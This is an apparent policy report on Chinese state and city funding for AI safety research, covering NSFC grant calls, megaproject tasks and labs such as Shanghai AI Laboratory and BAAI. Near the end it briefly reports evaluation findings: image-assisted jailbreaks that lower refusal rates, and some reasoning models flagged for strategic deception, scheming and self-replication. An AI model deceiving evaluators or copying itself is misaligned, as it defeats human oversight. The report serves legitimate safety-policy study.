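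- how abilities emerge in generative models
- new, more efficient model designs
- cheaper training and use of large models
- aligning large models with values and safety requirements
- automatic evaluation
- specialized models for industries such as finance and medicine

The foundation planned six one-year grants of 500,000 yuan each, so the whole program was worth 3 million yuan. If each topic received one grant, alignment and evaluation together got 1 million yuan, about $140,000.

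The alignment topic called for actual alignment research. NSFC wanted methods that match models to human values and preferences, work in new situations, withstand deliberate attacks and keep training stable. It did not specify whether "human values" included political ones. For evaluation, it asked for standards and test data on factual accuracy, usefulness, logic, harmlessness, instruction following and the handling of long documents. Only some of these criteria count as safety, even under the middle rule.

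NSFC made the program easy to enter by not counting its grants toward the limit on how many projects a scientist may apply for or hold. An established professor could therefore add one without giving up another project. This is a sensible way to get good groups to try a new subject quickly. But a one-year grant is too short to build a research group around, and a professor could hardly promise a new doctoral student support from it.

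Other special programs from the same period were much larger. In 2023, NSFC planned to spend about 20 million yuan over three years on seven grants for new kinds of integrated circuits. In NSFC's *2024年度国家自然科学基金委员会管理科学部专项项目指南* (2024), the management department offered about five grants averaging 2 million yuan for research on generative AI in business, including product development and personalized marketing. Those grants total around 10 million yuan over four years, more than three times the budget of the basic research program.

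NSFC set these terms before it chose any winners, so they show what it planned to spend. Identifying the winning projects requires searching its award records.

### A larger call a year later

The next program, "Frontier Exploration of Data Science and AI" (数据科学与人工智能前沿探索), was more than ten times as large, with 35 million yuan for 10 to 15 projects over two years. NSFC took applications in December 2024. It listed incomplete rules for governance and safety among the weaknesses of Chinese AI, along with scarce data and expensive training. Three of the program's 12 topics came under the heading "AI governance and safety."

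One of these is about evaluating AI agents. Researchers were to look for security and privacy risks in how an agent perceives its surroundings, makes plans and works with other agents, then build a test system that can be extended as the technology develops. They were also to develop attacks that transfer between agents, because defenders need to know whether an attack that works on one will work on others.

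The topic on "intrinsically safe and controllable" models is more mixed. NSFC asked for ways to explain why models are vulnerable, including tools that make the activity of artificial neurons visible. This is interpretability research, and an alignment team could well have applied. The same topic includes watermarks and fingerprints that prove who owns a model, which protect a company's property but do little to make the model safer. It also covers detecting and correcting abnormal behavior while a model is in use.

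The last of the three topics covers alignment, the detection of AI-generated content, and fairness. Applicants could study the principles of safety alignment and work on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behavior, or they could build a better detector for fake videos. NSFC said that applicants did not have to cover everything in a topic, so a team could win funding under this one without doing any alignment research.

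If the money was spread evenly over the 12 topics, the three on governance and safety would have received about 8.8 million yuan over two years, or 4.4 million a year, and the topic that mentions alignment about 2.9 million over the same period. These are rough estimates, since NSFC did not promise an equal split or even one project per topic. Some projects under other topics may also help with safety, such as those under two topics that involve reducing hallucinations.

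NSFC required applicants for these grants to describe their tests on Chinese hardware and software and their plans for releasing algorithms and models as open source. Anyone leading an NSFC project of 2 million yuan or more approved in 2024 could not apply. The grants end on 31 December 2026, and it is not clear whether another program will continue the work.

### Does Concordia's judgment still hold?

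Concordia's view was reasonable when it appeared. Concordia published its first report on AI safety in China in October 2023, according to *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), before NSFC announced the generative AI program. That program, with perhaps 1 million yuan for alignment and evaluation, would not have changed Concordia's conclusion.

The 2024 call is a better challenge because it gave safety its own section and used terms that international researchers would recognize, such as red-teaming and safety alignment. A quarter of its topics came under safety and governance, though these included copyright protection and fake-video detection. That share compares well with the ambitious standard set by a November 2023 appeal, which urged that a third of AI research and development funding go to safety. Sixth Tone reported that the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the governance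 scholar Xue Lan had signed the appeal.

But the sum is still small for a national funder. At 4.4 million yuan a year, the safety topics would receive about one ten-thousandth of NSFC's 2026 grant budget. "No major state investment" still fairly describes NSFC's dedicated calls on safety. It may not describe ordinary grants, and Concordia's own data suggest that researchers were getting support from some source.

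Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China*, published in May 2024, counted nearly 15 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety a month over the previous six months, up from an average of six a month over the seven months before that. Most of the 11 leading research groups it identified were in universities, where state grants commonly fund research. The new program cannot explain the growth, because its grants began only in March 2024. Professors may have used general grants with broader titles, and companies and state-backed laboratories also contributed.

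Some of the work had no dedicated funding. Fu Jie, an interpretability researcher then visiting the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, told Sixth Tone that he spent less than 30 percent of his time on safety research, partly because of inadequate funding, especially from industry. He said many researchers relied on "self-motivation or voluntary investment of their time and effort." One researcher's experience is weak evidence about a whole country, but it is consistent with Concordia's finding that interpretability of frontier models received less attention than other areas.

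### What the award database shows

NSFC's public award database is the best place to look for ordinary grants. A typical entry lists a project's title, number, leader, host institution and grant type, and the records of finished projects can include an abstract and a report of results. An analyst can use these records to find which universities have won grants on adversarial attacks or to test whether the word "alignment" (对齐) has become more common in titles.

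Finding the winners of a particular program is harder. In its special calls, NSFC let applicants choose their own project titles and told them to put the program's name at the start of the application text, which is not public. A search for the program's name could therefore miss every award. An analyst would have to search for special grants with the right dates and then judge from the titles which ones belong to the program.

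The database also lacks most of the information needed to calculate total safety funding. It lists only funded projects, so it doesn't show whether alignment proposals are rare or whether reviewers reject them. Each grant amount covers a whole project, and a team funded for "trustworthy vision models" may spend a tenth of the money on safety or all of it. Researchers also change direction, so someone who won a four-year general grant in 2022, before ChatGPT, may now be using it to study jailbreaks under a title that mentions only text classification.

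Grant acknowledgments in published papers can show some of the safety work that NSFC funds. *M3-SafetyBench*, by Yang, Cheng and colleagues, presents a set of safety tests for Chinese language models that covers both general use and education and separates "content safety" from "functional safety". It credits three NSFC grants, along with Beijing's own science foundation, a fund backed by the technology company Ant Group and a talent program. The acknowledgment gives the NSFC grant numbers but not the grants' titles or amounts. A reader has to look the grants up in the database to learn what NSFC originally agreed to fund, and even then cannot tell how much of the money paid for the tests.

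## What do the AI megaproject and the national key programs pay for?

NSFC mostly leaves the research question to scientists. In the New Generation AI megaproject, the science ministry (MOST) chose the questions, specified what the winners had to deliver, and invited groups of institutions to compete for each task. The megaproject's calls for 2018, 2020, 2021 and 2022 offered 2.44 billion yuan in total for 75 tasks. One task was about AI safety in general. In most of the others where safety came up, it was one requirement for a system that MOST wanted for a different reason.

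### How a megaproject differs from a grant

Colvin and colleagues trace the megaprojects to a 2006 science plan. The first 16 included the C919 airliner, a lunar lander and three military projects about which no information is public. The government began a new series in 2016, which runs until 2030 and includes AI. The format suits alignment less well than aircraft, because engineers can state in advance how far an aircraft must fly, while researchers do not agree on how to measure whether a model is aligned.

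NSFC set no performance score for the alignment topic in its call on generative AI, but megaproject teams have much less freedom. MOST's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2021年度项目申报指南* (2021) required each bid to cover all the research listed under a task and meet all the task's goals. A typical project could have up to five subprojects and ten institutions, and would last three to five years. In its notice for the same round, MOST (2021) asked applicants for an outline of about 3,000 characters before the full proposal. Colvin and colleagues report that evaluators can combine separate applicants into one consortium.

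MOST's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南* allowed one or two projects for most tasks. If the top two bids scored about the same and took clearly different technical approaches, MOST could fund both for a first stage, then evaluate them and decide how to continue. This rule makes sense when researchers do not yet know which methods work, although it favors methods that produce results in time for the evaluation.

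Megaproject teams also often have to raise matching funds. Under a 2:1 rule, a team that receives 20 million yuan from the state must find at least 40 million elsewhere, for example from a company or a local government. If a state institute supplies the matching funds, they are public money too, and the official budget understates what the state spends.

MOST has generally not required matching funds for basic theory, and its *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南* (2022) also exempted a task on AI law. These exemptions matter for safety research because a company has an obvious reason to help pay for a better chip or a faster port crane, but less reason to fund work that might keep its own product off the market.

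| Round | State budget (yuan) | Tasks | Average per task | Matching money, as a ratio to state money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 870 million | 16 | 54 million | At least 1:1 for key technologies, 2:1 for chips |
| 2020 | 560 million | 22 | 25 million | At least 2:1 for key technologies and applications, 1:1 for chips |
| 2021 | 534 million | 21 | 25 million | At least 2:1 outside basic theory, 4:1 for two farming tasks |
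| 2022 | 472 million | 16 | 30 million | At least 2:1 for most technology and application tasks |

The averages are only a rough guide because MOST did not say how it would divide the money, except for a 2022 task for young scientists, which had 40 million yuan for up to eight projects.

### The one task on AI safety in general

In 2020, MOST sought a team to develop an "AI safety theory and a verification platform" (人工智能安全理论及验证平台). The work was mainly on formal verification and testing. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a certain property for every input in a given range. For example, engineers might try to prove that changes smaller than a certain size to an image of a stop sign can't make a network read it as a speed limit sign.

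Proofs are difficult for large networks, so the task also included ways to search for failures. In differential testing, engineers give several systems the same input and look for differences in the outputs. In mutation testing, they introduce small faults and check whether their tests detect them. The team had to develop methods for testers who can see inside a model and for those who can see only its outputs. It also had to study how to train models that resist malicious inputs, and how to assess an AI system's safety from development through use.

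MOST set these targets, among others:

- at least three automated techniques for attack and defense
- formal verification of at least three common types of deep learning model, with at least a million parameters
- combined checks of software and hardware in at least three hardware environments
- near-real-time defense and performance tests for networks with around 100 million parameters
- a platform on which researchers can stage attacks on AI systems and defend against them

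These were serious aims for 2020, but models soon outgrew them. In 2022, MOST asked other teams to support the training of models with more than 100 billion parameters. That is 100,000 times the minimum size the safety task set for formal verification, and about 1,000 times the size of the networks in its defense tests.

Formal verification also needs a precisely defined property. "The output does not change when the image changes slightly" is such a property, but nobody has a comparable formula for "the model is not deceiving its evaluators." The task therefore counts under the middle rule because it includes work on robustness and evaluation, but it does not count under the narrow rule.

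If MOST had divided the 2020 budget evenly, the task would have received about 25 million yuan over three to five years. Under the 2:1 rule, the partners would have added at least 51 million. The state's share alone is nearly three times the estimated 8.8 million yuan for the three safety topics in NSFC's larger AI call of 2024. Megaproject tasks are rare, but a single one can receive more money than a whole NSFC program.

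To find out what the state got for this money, an outsider would start with the award list and then look for papers that carry the project number. The list Colvin and colleagues found for the 2018 round named the winners but omitted the size of each award and the matching funds. Universities and government institutes led all but two of those projects, so an academic institution is most likely to lead the safety task too. Papers would show which methods the team had worked on, but not necessarily whether it had built the platform or met the million-parameter target, which MOST would assess in its final evaluation.

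### Security, causes and "trustworthiness"

The 2018 round had no dedicated safety task. MOST's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南* included the security and explainability of neural networks, and attacks on them, in a broad task on new network designs. The consultation draft, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南征求意见稿*, had explainability in the same task but not attacks or security, which the drafters evidently added at someone's urging.

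Another 2018 task included the term "loss of control" (失控), years before it became common in Chinese policy on advanced AI. MOST wanted researchers to combine human judgment with machine intelligence so that AI's limitations would not lead to risky decisions or a system running out of control. MOST was concerned about fragile systems in uncertain conditions. A project on AI that resists human control might have fit, but the task did not require one. MOST set no numerical targets because it let applicants in that round propose their own.

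The 2021 task closest to AI security was on machine learning that protects data and privacy. MOST asked for ways to train a shared model across many devices without exposing users' data, and for defenses against cyberattacks, adversarial examples and poisoned training data. The methods had to support at least four mainstream software frameworks and be efficient enough for practical use on a million devices. The task fits the broad rule best because its main purpose was privacy, though its work on adversarial examples would also count under the middle rule.

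A 2021 theory task on cause and effect may have been more useful for safety in the long run. Machine learning models often rely on coincidences in their training data. For instance, a medical model might learn to recognize the scanner used at the hospital with the sickest patients instead of the disease itself. MOST wanted methods for removing such false associations, expecting this to make models safer, more robust and easier to explain. It planned up to four projects, with tests in at least three large-scale settings. As with NSFC's plan for explainable AI, this research could also make models more capable.

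By August 2022, when MOST issued its next call, large language and image models had become a priority. The call offered up to eight one-year projects on "foundation models," general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. MOST wanted these models to be more explainable, and required their "trustworthiness" (可信性) to rise by 20 percent after structured knowledge was added. The improvement had to be statistically significant, but MOST did not define trustworthiness or say how to measure it, so a team could have chosen whichever measure suited it, such as factual accuracy or resistance to attack.

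MOST did require these teams to take public tests on a platform it designated, and the results affected whether they received further money. Such a platform could become a powerful safety tool if the state added tests for dangerous behavior. The 2022 targets mainly concerned performance, versatility and efficient use of Chinese chips. Teams also had to release their technical solutions or algorithms under permissive open-source licenses, a policy that is in some tension with TC260's later warnings about flaws spreading through open-source models.

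The table lists other tasks in which safety, robustness or explainability was a secondary aim.

| Round | Task | Safety-related element | Stated target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Group intelligence | Verifying and explaining group behavior | Applicants set their own |
| 2020 | Brain-inspired neural networks | Robustness and explainability | Performance in noise better by an order of magnitude |
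| 2020 | Advanced machine learning theory | Explainable methods, among many topics | A verifiable system with open code |
| 2020 | Cars with shared human and AI control | Safe, explainable driving decisions | Drivers rate predictability and satisfaction at least 8 out of 10 |
| 2020 | Swarms of unmanned vehicles | Trustworthy planning under interference | At least 100 units and three kinds of safety test |
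| 2020 | Tumor imaging | Explanations that doctors can use | Doctors accept more than 90 percent of results |
| 2021 | Continual learning | Robust, reliable and verifiable learning | Test data for at least three kinds of task |
| 2021 | Training many AI agents together | Safe interaction between agents | At least 1,000 agents in three or more settings |
| 2022 | New AI theory by young scientists | Safe and trustworthy AI, among several problems | Applicants set their own |
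| 2022 | Models of how students learn | Explainable predictions | Tools to assess the quality of explanations |
| 2022 | Human–machine teamwork | Measures of consistency and trustworthiness | Users' trust rises by at least 20 percent |

A team could meet some of these targets without making its system more reliable. A friendlier interface could be enough to meet the 2022 trust target, but a driver who trusts an unreliable autopilot is in more danger than one who distrusts it. The target for tumor imaging has a similar weakness, because doctors may accept a wrong diagnosis if the explanation sounds convincing. Trust and acceptance are useful measures only alongside independent checks of accuracy, some of which MOST required in both tasks.

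### Law and ethics

The 2022 task on "trustworthy AI" legislation was the only one in the four rounds that was mainly about governance. MOST asked for research on whether existing laws work for AI, how to audit algorithms, and how to classify the risks of AI products. The scope included transparency, fairness, accountability and whether people can control an algorithm, with self-driving cars, medicine and the courts as examples.

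Most of the targets were quantities. The winners had to analyze at least ten existing legal regimes, assess the legal environment in two industries, run five experiments on social governance and produce at least 20 legislative proposals, technical standards or reports. They also had to build a searchable AI knowledge platform covering at least five countries, and write a plan for legal education that more than two universities would adopt. Their system for assessing product risks had to cover at least three types, but MOST did not specify which. A team could have included severe misuse or loss of control, but it could also have met the target with privacy, discrimination and traffic accidents.

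Twenty documents is a lot for one project, and the target is little indication of their quality. But the task gave legal scholars access to money that usually goes to engineers, and it tied research directly to lawmaking, which foundation grants rarely do.

### Key programs with AI inside them

The National Key Research and Development Program is a much larger source of money, but its AI work is spread across many fields. For the 2018 cycle, Colvin and colleagues collected award lists for 62 of its programs, covering 1,216 projects worth 21.98 billion yuan, or about 18 million yuan per project. They found no active program devoted to AI. They searched the guides for AI-related keywords and found 61 projects in 22 programs, but after reading the descriptions they classified only 11 as mainly AI research. Their estimate of $24 million (162 million yuan) covers those 11 projects. Many of the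 other descriptions used terms such as "artificial intelligence" for work that had little or nothing to do with it.

The word *anquan* causes the same problem in these programs. The 2023 guide to a program on social governance budgeted 375 million yuan for 25 tasks under the political goal of a "Peaceful China" (平安中国). Its five areas included technology and equipment for "social *anquan*," meaning public safety, as well as smart courts and government supervision. Some of these tools probably use AI, but the program's purpose is to protect society and help officials govern it. In 2020, the megaproject had a similar task for a system to detect social risks by combining public information from 100,000 sources in at least 20 languages. Neither counts as research on making AI safe, even under the broad rule, unless a particular project also studies the safety of the AI it uses.

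The 2023 guide to a program on advanced computing and new software had a larger budget, 597 million yuan for 18 tasks. Its aims included confidential computing, which protects data even while a computer processes it. This could help a hospital train a model on patient records without exposing them, so a project to do that would qualify as AI security. The program as a whole focused on faster computers, better storage and the software to run them.

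The computing program also set an unusual condition for some joint projects between the central government and a province. Any team could apply, but it had to give at least one subproject to Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou. The state can thus guarantee a chosen institution a share of the money even when the competition is formally open.

Since the 2023 reform, other bodies have taken over programs that MOST used to run. In December 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2025) issued the guides for seven key programs, including ones on intelligent robots, industrial software and advanced computing. Robots and industrial systems need safety engineering, so the ministry has good reason to fund work on reliability, but a project on deceptive language models would be harder to fit into any of the seven programs.

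### Who can still read the guides?

This money has become harder to trace since 2022. That August, MOST marked its megaproject guide as visible only to registered users of the state's research management system. The social governance and computing guides had the same restriction in 2023.

Outsiders can still find some guides despite the restriction, because universities post copies so that their staff can apply. Which guides are available depends on what universities happen to leave online. The pages of these copies carry the institution's name and what looks like an account code, which would make it easy to trace who shared them.

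In May 2022, Peking University's medical campus posted *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南建议* (2022), a consultation draft of the guide that MOST restricted three months later. In the draft, the task on how students learn had "explainable" in its title and required predictions to be at least 85 percent accurate. MOST dropped both from the final version but added a requirement for tools to assess explanations. Searching only the titles would therefore suggest that explainability had become less important, although the new target required more work on it.

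The megaproject is now called the New Generation AI National Science and Technology Major Program, and its own office issues the calls for applications. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Science and Technology's *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025) announced a round that accepted applications in Shanghai from 7 to 30 November 2025. The notice covers eligibility and how to upload documents, but gives no topics or budget. For the first 2026 round, NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"* (2026) directed researchers to log in or email the grants office for the full guide.

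The program office's guide for that round opens with four research areas and six two-year tasks. Earlier guides gave the budget at this point, but this one does not. The first task is to build AI agents that propose scientific hypotheses, design experiments and analyze the results. The guide makes safety a condition of use. The agents must follow common operating constraints, and a larger system must be able to coordinate them and run them safely. The guide's title limits it to "public projects" (公开项目), which implies that the office has other projects outside the open call.

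The 2023 restrictions also covered courts and computer storage, so they look like a general rule for state research programs rather than secrecy about AI safety. Practice varies. In March 2026, NSFC publicly announced a call for the brain science megaproject and attached the guide. But attachments to public notices can require a login, so the announcement alone does not prove that brain research is more open than AI research.

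### Promises and budgets

Colvin and colleagues sort official spending figures by how likely the money is to be real. "Actual" spending has already happened. "Estimated" spending is probably under way, and "budgeted" spending is what an established program plans to spend in the coming year. "Aspirational" spending has been announced but is doubtful because of its source or timeframe, such as a sum for a program that does not exist yet.

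They classified the megaproject's 870 million yuan for 2018 as budgeted, because MOST had named the winners but not the amounts. The sums in the later guides should also be classified as budgeted until there is evidence of what MOST paid. These sums should also be spread over the years each project runs. If the 534 million yuan for 2021 was budgeted for projects of three to five years, it came to between 107 million and 178 million yuan a year.

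Recent promises are further from actual funding. The 2026–2030 plan gives no amount for its entry on interpretability, and the megaproject's overall goals in 2026 have no amount either. Those goals include a "relatively complete" system of AI laws and ethical norms, world leadership in AI, and wider use of AI in the economy and national defense. They do not require any ministry to fund a safety project, and without an amount they do not even count as aspirational spending.

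If MOST divided each round's money evenly among its tasks, the 2020 safety task would account for about 1 percent of the 2.44 billion yuan in the four rounds with known budgets. Adding the 2021 tasks on privacy and causal reasoning and the 2022 task on law, and excluding the young scientists' money in 2022, raises the figure to about 105 million yuan, or 4 percent. This rough estimate may be too high because legal research costs much less than designing chips, but it also leaves out safety work inside the other tasks. None of the 75 tasks was mainly about alignment or the severe risks of frontier models, so the narrow count for these rounds is zero.

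## How do Shanghai and Beijing fund laboratories that work on AI safety?

Shanghai and Beijing fund whole laboratories, whose directors then decide much of what to study. In the megaproject, by contrast, officials choose a task and pay a team to finish it. Grant totals don't include the laboratories' core funding. No known city budget, procurement notice or AI policy gives a figure for safety work at any of these laboratories, and their total budgets are mostly unknown too.

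### The new-type research institution

Shanghai and Beijing fund laboratories that work on AI safety mainly as "new-type research institutions" (新型研发机构). A city sets one up, often with a university or a ministry, and provides core funding, premises and computing power. In 2019 guidance, the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) described these institutions as independent legal entities with several sources of investment and flexible hiring. They can register as public institutions, nonprofits or companies.

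The freedom in hiring matters a lot in AI, where laboratories compete with technology companies for engineers. New-type institutions can make these engineers better offers than universities can, because universities have limited permanent posts and fairly rigid pay scales.

Shanghai's first new-type institution was a brain science center, which the city approved in August 2018. The center's 2025 budget (上海脑科学与类脑研究中心, *上海市2025年市级单位预算*) describes it as an independent legal entity that the city funds in full. The center takes on national and city research projects, recruits scientists from China and abroad, and can manage projects on the government's behalf. It also published a budget for 2026. New-type institutions can therefore be quite open about their finances, at least when, like this one, they belong to a city department.

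### Looking for Shanghai AI Laboratory in the budget

Shanghai AI Laboratory is the most prominent laboratory in this field. Shanghai's acting mayor unveiled it in July 2020 at a ceremony where investment deals worth more than 30 billion yuan were also signed, according to *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (He, 2020). These deals, which included eight investment funds and 36 industrial projects from companies such as Baidu and Huawei, were not the laboratory's budget.

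In *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, looked for Chinese equivalents of the British and American AI safety institutes. It found that Shanghai's government funds the laboratory. The central government may also contribute, especially if unofficial reports that it is a national laboratory are correct. As evidence of the city's funding, IAPS cites a 2021 plan for AI algorithms. Four city departments issued the plan together, so the money could come from any of several budgets.

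The Shanghai science commission planned to spend 7.58 billion yuan in 2026, including 6.26 billion from the city. Its budget lists 27 units, including the science museum and the brain science center, but not Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory could still receive money through broad categories such as "special basic research" (1.11 billion yuan) or high-technology research (1.66 billion), which the budget does not break down by recipient.

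The commission's budget itemizes small sums, including 4.34 million yuan for a startup competition and 3 million for a brain-mapping platform, and contains a detailed justification for repairing a training college's north entrance. It does not list the AI laboratory, which probably means that the laboratory is funded through another channel, though it could also appear under another name. At least one standards project lists the laboratory as the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center, so a search of budgets or procurement notices needs to include both names.

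### A grant program run through the laboratory

A small grant program shows more clearly how city money moves through the laboratory. In April 2025, the science commission and the laboratory published *关于发布 2025 年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知* (2025), a call for basic research on large models. It offered up to two one-year grants of 500,000 yuan for each of nine technical topics, for a maximum of 9 million yuan. One project per topic could qualify for a second grant of 1 million yuan if its results were excellent, which would bring the maximum to 18 million yuan. A separate topic offered up to three smaller grants for studying how well the program was managed.

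After reviewers chose a project, the laboratory negotiated the project's outputs, targets and tests with the team, and a team that could not reach agreement lost the grant. Project budgets had to follow the laboratory's rules for basic research funds. Applicants had to deliver five paper copies to its building and could not send them by post or courier.

Only one topic began from a safety risk. Researchers were to detect AI-generated material, even when someone tries to disguise it, and trace it to the model that made it, which counts under the broad rule. Another topic, on models whose answers can be traced to their sources, was meant to address poor explainability, so it counts under the middle rule. Neither is about alignment or severe risks, so none of the 9 million yuan in first-stage grants counts under the narrow rule. At most 1 million yuan counts under the middle rule and at most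 2 million under the broad rule.

Three other topics in the Shanghai call were robots that explore and teach themselves new skills, models that keep evolving as their surroundings change, and agents that can plan long tasks with greater autonomy. Shanghai required a general assessment of ethical risks but did not ask these teams to study how to control such systems. TC260 later warned about self-improving AI.

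Safety received a minor share of this one small external program, which is the only direct sample here of how the city and the laboratory divide research money by topic. The program is weak evidence of how the laboratory uses its own staff and computers.

### What the laboratory does on safety

IAPS notes that safety is not the laboratory's stated focus. Its main aims are to support the Chinese AI industry and make technical breakthroughs. It nevertheless had a substantial record in safety testing by late 2024:

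| Project | What it does | Most serious risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCompass | Ranks models on existing tests, six of them related to safety | Toxic or false answers, bias, vulnerability to attack |
| MM-SafetyBench | Checks whether images make models answer harmful questions | Misuse, across 13 scenarios |
| *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond* | Compares models that handle text, code, images and video | Dangerous chemicals, hacking tools |
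| FLAMES | Tests Chinese-language answers against five groups of values | Physical and mental harm |
| SALAD-Bench | Tests models, attacks on them and defenses | Biological, chemical and cyber weapons, manipulation |
| PsySafe | Tests groups of AI agents with "dark" personality traits | Deception and manipulation by agents |

MM-SafetyBench is typical of this work. It found that models were less likely to refuse a harmful request, such as how to make a bomb, when the user attached a related picture, and it turned this finding into a test that others could run. Building such a test costs little compared with training a large model, and developers can use the results right away. But the results provide little evidence about whether a model would behave well if it had goals of its own.

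FLAMES is harder to classify, and arguably only part of it is alignment research. It scores models on fairness and data protection, but also on legality and "essential traditional Chinese values" such as harmony and courtesy. A model could score badly for dangerous advice or for rudeness.

Zhou Bowen, a former IBM researcher, became director in 2024. At the World AI Conference that July, he said safety technology was lagging behind capabilities and called for more investment. He argues that safety and capability should rise together, a principle he calls the "AI-45° Law" after the line they would form on a graph. His plan, as IAPS describes it, has three stages. The first uses current methods, such as training on human feedback. In the second, researchers intervene directly in a model's internal workings. The third, "reflectable AI," involves causal explanations and "value training," but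 it is unclear what methods Zhou has in mind.

The laboratory also influences standards. It leads a safety evaluation group under an industry association managed by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, it helped draft a guide to testing multimodal models. In March 2026, TC260 set up a dedicated AI safety working group with Zhou as its chair. At the group's first meeting, he called for anticipating frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). Some of the work the city funds may therefore end up in national standards.

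It is unclear how many of the laboratory's researchers work on safety. A safety benchmark paper may list a dozen people, some of whom probably spend most of their time making models more capable.

### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

The laboratory's most important work on severe risks is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which it published with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework is a voluntary guide for developers of general-purpose models. It covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and wider effects on society, and resembles the safety policies that several Western AI companies had already adopted.

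A developer following the framework identifies the risks, sets thresholds, analyzes the model, compares the results with the thresholds and then reduces any risk that is too high. A further stage, governance, covers who oversees the process and who must be informed.

The thresholds are the central idea. A red line marks a danger that the developer should treat as intolerable. A yellow line is an early warning that a model may be getting close. Together they create three zones:

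- **Green:** the developer can release the model normally and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** the developer needs stronger protections and should control who can use the model and how.
- **Red:** the developer should suspend development, release or both.

Evaluators place a model in a zone based on the environment where people use it, the source of the threat, and the capability that would make the harm possible. Suppose a model can correct mistakes in a procedure for growing a dangerous virus. The risk is much greater if anonymous users can reach it without filters than if ten vetted scientists use it on a closed network. A developer can therefore sometimes lower the risk without making the model less capable. This works less well for an open model than for a hosted chatbot, because the developer cannot control the environment after people download the model.

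The laboratory then applied the framework to more than 20 models across seven risk areas in its technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). No model reached the red zone.

| Risk area | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
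| Strategic deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow could not be ruled out for most models |

The seventh area was collusion between AI agents, for which the report's headline findings give no zone.

The wording on biological and chemical risks is rightly careful. A test can show that a model correctly answers questions about pathogens, but finding out whether it would help a novice get any further in a real laboratory requires a different and more expensive study. The researchers said they would need detailed threat modeling and deeper assessment to make stronger claims.

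The results for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, matter more for alignment. These were the models that showed warning signs on deception and self-replication. If the training that improves reasoning also makes such behavior more likely, developers can't expect the problem to go away as models improve. The report does not establish whether this training causes the behavior.

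The finding of "no red lines crossed" offers limited reassurance. The laboratory that drew the lines also builds models, and drawing them gave it a lot of control over the result. Nobody is obliged to stop if a model reaches the red zone. The findings also date from mid-2025, and models have become far more capable since then. Concordia AI reports that Zhang Yaqin, a professor at Tsinghua, said in a December 2025 lecture that the threat of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse had risen from "low" to "medium."

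Still, the framework and the report are frontier safety research by a state-funded Chinese laboratory, and both count under the narrow rule. Their cost is unknown. Most of it was probably salaries and computing time, which the laboratory could cover from core funding without listing a project anywhere.

### Shanghai's smaller institutions

In July 2024, the laboratory's governance research center and a city center for testing information security launched the Shanghai AI Safety Governance Laboratory. Shanghai's economic and informatization authority and the city's branch of the CAC supported the launch. The new body's stated aims were to research safety standards, develop governance tools, promote cooperation and serve the AI industry.

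The laboratory's new name doesn't necessarily mean new funding, since two existing organizations could staff it with people they already employed. No separate budget or headcount is known, and IAPS found little activity in the laboratory's first few months. Its founders' expertise and the CAC's involvement suggest a focus on testing and compliance, which would mostly fall under the broad rule.

The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, founded in 2020 with the city's support, is closer to academic computer science and works on AI, quantum computing and other fields. Its leader is Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who signed the 2023 appeal for a third of AI research funding to go to safety.

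The institute's visible safety role is mainly bringing people together. According to Guangming Daily, it helped organize China's official side event at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It and Shanghai AI Laboratory were also partners in a Shanghai meeting on AI deception, whose participants included Yao and Geoffrey Hinton. According to *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, a page from the organizers, the participants called for international cooperation to keep advanced AI controllable. Such conferences cost much less than technical research, so even if they influence policy, they are little evidence of how much of the institute's research budget goes to safety.

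### Beijing's model builders

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) opened in 2018 and is funded by the Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). It develops large models, provides computing infrastructure and hosts one of China's most prestigious AI conferences. No public figures are known for its safety spending or staff.

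BAAI has paid attention to extreme risks for longer than most Chinese institutions. It convened the groups behind the 2019 Beijing AI Principles, which called for continuous research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Its 2023 and 2024 conferences included AI safety forums with foreign researchers such as Stuart Russell, and it cohosted an international dialogue where participants discussed catastrophic and existential risks. IAPS considers this convening work BAAI's most significant contribution to safety.

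BAAI's technical work has been more mixed. In 2024, FlagEval, its platform for testing models, had a "safety and values" section with 17 categories. Seven covered topics such as national image, territorial unity, ideology and the socialist economy. Others covered cyberattacks, crime and private data, which safety researchers elsewhere would recognize as safety concerns, and one covered "family virtues." None tested whether a model could copy itself or escape human control.

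FlagSafe, a newer platform that BAAI released in May 2026 with several universities and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is more promising. Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026) describes work on attacking models to find weaknesses, defending them, and looking inside them. Looking inside models could help researchers detect deception. But so far this is an announcement, and independent results are needed to show whether the tools work.

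The Beijing Institute for General AI also builds AI, but takes a different approach. The computer scientist Zhu Song-Chun founded it in 2020, with the city's backing, after many years at the University of California, Los Angeles. He wants to build systems that learn from small amounts of data and have something like a set of values, instead of relying on ever larger language models.

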